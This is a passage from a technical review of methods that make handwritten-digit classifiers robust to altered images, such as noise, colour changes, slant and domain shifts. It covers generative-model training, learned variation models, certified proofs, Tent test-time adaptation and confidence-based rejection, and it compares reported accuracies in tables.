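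On noisy digits, the three robust methods ranked as expected, given the images each can include. Reweighting gained 4 to 5 points, moving the images gained 8, and the generative model gained 14 to 17. But the simpler method of adding slight noise in training did almost as well as the generative model on both kinds of noise. The generative model beat it more clearly on unaltered digits (by 6 points) and USPS (by 9 points). Every method had difficulty with cut-outs. The best result on them was 65.2%, from DRAGEN, an earlier method that also uses a VAE.

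The classifier in this trial was very small, with eight hidden units and input images of 14 by 14 pixels. After ordinary training, it classified unaltered digits less accurately than the linear classifier of 1998, which scored 88%. A large convolutional network may gain less from the method. The network trained with slight noise also classified very noisy digits better than clean ones, which is another reason for caution. Wen and Yang report no spread over repeated runs, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. They also chose $\varepsilon$ for the best average over all their validation sets, which would favour the method if those sets included altered digits.

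USPS digits differed from MNIST digits in size as well as handwriting, so the gain on USPS doesn't reflect new handwriting alone either. The conversion enlarged each USPS image to 30 pixels and placed it in a 48-pixel frame, so a digit could fill at most 63% of the frame's height, compared with 71% in MNIST. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from size, which preprocessing could correct.

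The VAE version takes longer to train, but the finished classifier runs at the same speed as one trained the ordinary way. In a separate trial on electricity data, training took 494 seconds for the VAE version and 143 seconds for the ordinary one.

### Learned models of variation

A different approach starts with examples of one particular change, such as day and night, and trains a network to produce it. Robey, Hassani and Pappas proposed this in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020). Their generator $G(x,\delta)$ takes an image $x$ and a short list of numbers $\delta$, and returns the same digit under different conditions. It learns from two sets of images, one for each condition, which need neither labels nor matching pairs. The classifier then trains on

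$$\min_w\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\delta}\ L\big(y_i, F(G(x_i,\delta), w)\big)$$

This method resembles adversarial training, but for MNIST and SVHN $\delta$ contains only two numbers instead of 784 pixel changes. A program can follow the gradient, or it can draw several values of $\delta$ at random and either keep the most harmful or train on all of them.

Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, reports trials on digits with coloured backgrounds. After ordinary training on blue backgrounds, a network scored 84.4% on red ones. Training with the learned model raised this to 97.3% with random draws and 91.8% with gradient steps. Adversarial training against small pixel changes gave 82.4%, slightly worse than ordinary training.

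In a harder version, every 0 in the training set had a red background and every other digit a blue one. On test digits that all had red backgrounds, the ordinary network scored 9.8%. Zeros make up 9.8% of the MNIST test images, so the network had probably learned to classify any image with a red background as 0. With the learned model, accuracy rose to 97.4%, because the generator had produced each digit in both colours and the classifier could no longer use colour to identify the digit.

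The method also worked on photographs of house numbers. For networks trained on daytime SVHN images and tested on night-time ones, random draws raised accuracy from 33.3% to 68.2%, while gradient steps lowered it to 19.3%. Engstrom had also found random choices more effective than the gradient when searching over angles and positions. Random sampling is practical in both cases because there are only two or three numbers to vary.

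A generator trained on one collection can be reused on others. Robey and colleagues used the colour model from MNIST to train classifiers on blue versions of QMNIST and USPS, then tested them on red versions. Accuracy rose from 87.0% to 98.0% on QMNIST and from 89.9% to 93.3% on USPS. Each classifier was trained and tested on the same collection, so only the colour changed, and the result is not evidence that the method helps with new writers.

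The remedy depends on how well the generator imitates the real change. When the researchers stopped training a generator for SVHN contrast after ten steps, it produced noise, and the resulting classifier was no better than an ordinary one. They acknowledge that even a fully trained generator is not guaranteed to produce realistic output.

That problem affects the most impressive result on a geometric change. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) trained fully connected networks on MNIST and tested them on slanted digits from a generator. The last column gives the share of 500 correctly classified digits for which a program proved that a small amount of generated slant would not cause the error under test.

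| Training | Unaltered digits | Generated slant | Proof succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 71.6% | 62.4% |
| Invariant | 97.8% | 78.7% | 37.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 97.0% | 79.5% | 73.8% |
| With learned model of slant | 97.2% | 96.5% | 86.6% |

The learned model removed almost the entire loss but lowered accuracy on unaltered digits by 0.7 points. However, the plain convolutional network in the MNIST-C trial correctly classified 97.7% of digits slanted by an ordinary formula. The severity and the networks differ, but some of the errors behind the 71.6% figure may come from the unfamiliar look of generated images rather than from the slant. A test on digits that people wrote at a slant would show how much of the gain holds for real handwriting.

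Invariant and adversarial training had similar accuracy but very different proof rates, so the proofs provide information that accuracy doesn't. They require a lot of computation, though. The program had up to 20 minutes per digit in a related trial, and it can handle only small networks. For the ordinary network, it succeeded on 76 of 100 digits at a slant setting of 0.1 and on 4 at a setting of 0.2. A failed proof may mean that the program ran out of time, so it doesn't count as a classifier error.

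### Adaptation during use

All the remedies so far need some idea of the alteration before the classifier goes into use. Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues published in 2021, adapts a trained network to the images it meets, without their labels. It makes the network's answers more decisive by reducing their entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=0}^{9} p_k \ln p_k$$

which is zero when one digit has all the probability and highest when all ten are equally likely. For each batch of new images, the method works as follows.

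1. Calculate the mean and spread of each feature over the batch, and use them to rescale that feature.
2. Calculate the ten probabilities for each image and average the entropy over the batch.
3. Adjust only a scale and an offset for each feature in the direction that lowers this average. All the other weights stay fixed.

The first step can help by itself when an alteration affects every image alike. If a haze adds the same amount to a feature in every image, subtracting the batch average removes that amount. Digits shifted in different directions share no such offset, so this step corrects less. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Tent lowered the error rate of a network trained on SVHN when it classified digits from MNIST, MNIST-M and USPS.

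An answer with low entropy can still be wrong. Suppose the network is shown a 4 and gives a probability of 0.6 to 9 and 0.4 to 4. The entropy is 0.67, and raising either probability to 0.9 would reduce it to 0.33. But gradient descent raises the probability that is already larger, so for this image alone each step strengthens the wrong answer.

Other images in the batch share the same scales and offsets, so they can correct this if the network classifies most of them correctly, but they make it worse if it gets most of them wrong. In the extreme case, a network that classifies every image as an 8 with certainty has an entropy of zero, the best possible value. Brightened digits would be a useful test, since classifiers already label too many of them as 8s before adaptation.

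### Refusing doubtful digits

A form-reading program can pass a digit to a person when the classifier's highest probability is below a threshold. In *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, LeCun, Jackel and colleagues compared digit classifiers partly by measuring, where possible, the share of digits a program must reject in this way to bring the error rate on the rest below a target.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier reads 10,000 ordinary digits and 10,000 altered ones:

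| Highest probability | Ordinary digits | Errors | Altered digits | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or more | 9,500 | 10 | 7,000 | 700 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 300 | 20 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Below 0.90 | 200 | 70 | 1,500 | 800 |

When the classifier refuses no digits, its error rate on ordinary digits is 1%. At a threshold of 0.90, it refuses 2% of them and makes 30 errors among the 9,800 it accepts, or 0.3%. At a threshold of 0.99, it refuses 5% and the error rate falls to 0.1%.

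With the same threshold of 0.99, the classifier refuses 30% of the altered digits but misclassifies 700 of the 7,000 it accepts, an error rate of 10%. Someone who had chosen the threshold on ordinary digits would expect an error rate about a hundred times lower. The rise in refusals from 5% to 30% would at least be a warning.

The method fails in this way when a classifier is overconfident, and the usual calculation of probabilities doesn't prevent overconfidence. The probabilities depend on the gaps between the digits' scores, not on how closely the image resembles any training digit. With two possible digits, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. An alteration that doubles the gap therefore raises the confidence even if it adds no information about the digit.

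Refusing to classify digits when confidence is below 0.90 would have prevented few of the errors Goodfellow's maxout network made on adversarial examples, because its confidence in those wrong answers was usually higher. Refusal would work better with a method such as stochastic variational inference, whose confident answers were more often right in Ovadia's trial, but a person would still have to read every refused digit.

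### Large vision-language models

Large vision-language models train on huge collections of images and text, which probably include drawn, tilted and coloured digits. This makes the models worth testing, but it doesn't show that they read altered digits well. A high score on a general benchmark doesn't show this either, because the score averages over many tasks and the benchmark may include no altered digits.

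MNIST is also a poor test for these models because its images and labels have been public for decades and may be in their training data. A sound trial would use newly drawn digits, apply each alteration separately, show the same images to people, and report the model version, date and sample size. None of the trials described here included such a model.

### Alterations covered by each trial

The following table gives accuracies without and with each remedy. The networks and the severity of the alterations differ between rows, so the gains can't be used to rank the remedies.

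| Remedy | Tested on | Accuracy without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic distortion | Unaltered MNIST digits only | 98.4%, 99.3% |
| Training on moved and rotated copies | Worst of 775 positions and angles | 26.0%, 95.8% |
| Training on 30 other corruptions | MNIST-C, each corruption in turn | 91.2%, 92.6% |
| Training with slight noise | Gaussian noise | 65.9%, 81.7% |
| | Cut-outs | 59.3%, 61.3% |
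| Tangent distance | Unaltered MNIST digits only | about 97%, 98.9% |
| Rotation-equivariant network | Random rotation | 95.0%, 97.7% |
| Capsule network | Small affine changes | 66%, 79% |
| | MNIST-C | 91.2%, 77.6% |
| Robust optimisation with a generative model | Gaussian noise | 65.9%, 83.1% |
| | Cut-outs | 59.3%, 62.1% |
| | USPS | 60.2%, 71.8% |
| Learned model of variation | Background colour | 84.4%, 97.3% |
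| | SVHN, day to night | 33.3%, 68.2% |
| | Generated slant | 71.6%, 96.5% |
| Entropy minimisation (Tent) | SVHN to MNIST, MNIST-M and USPS | Higher on all three |
| Refusal | Unaltered digits | Answers unchanged; fewer errors among accepted digits |
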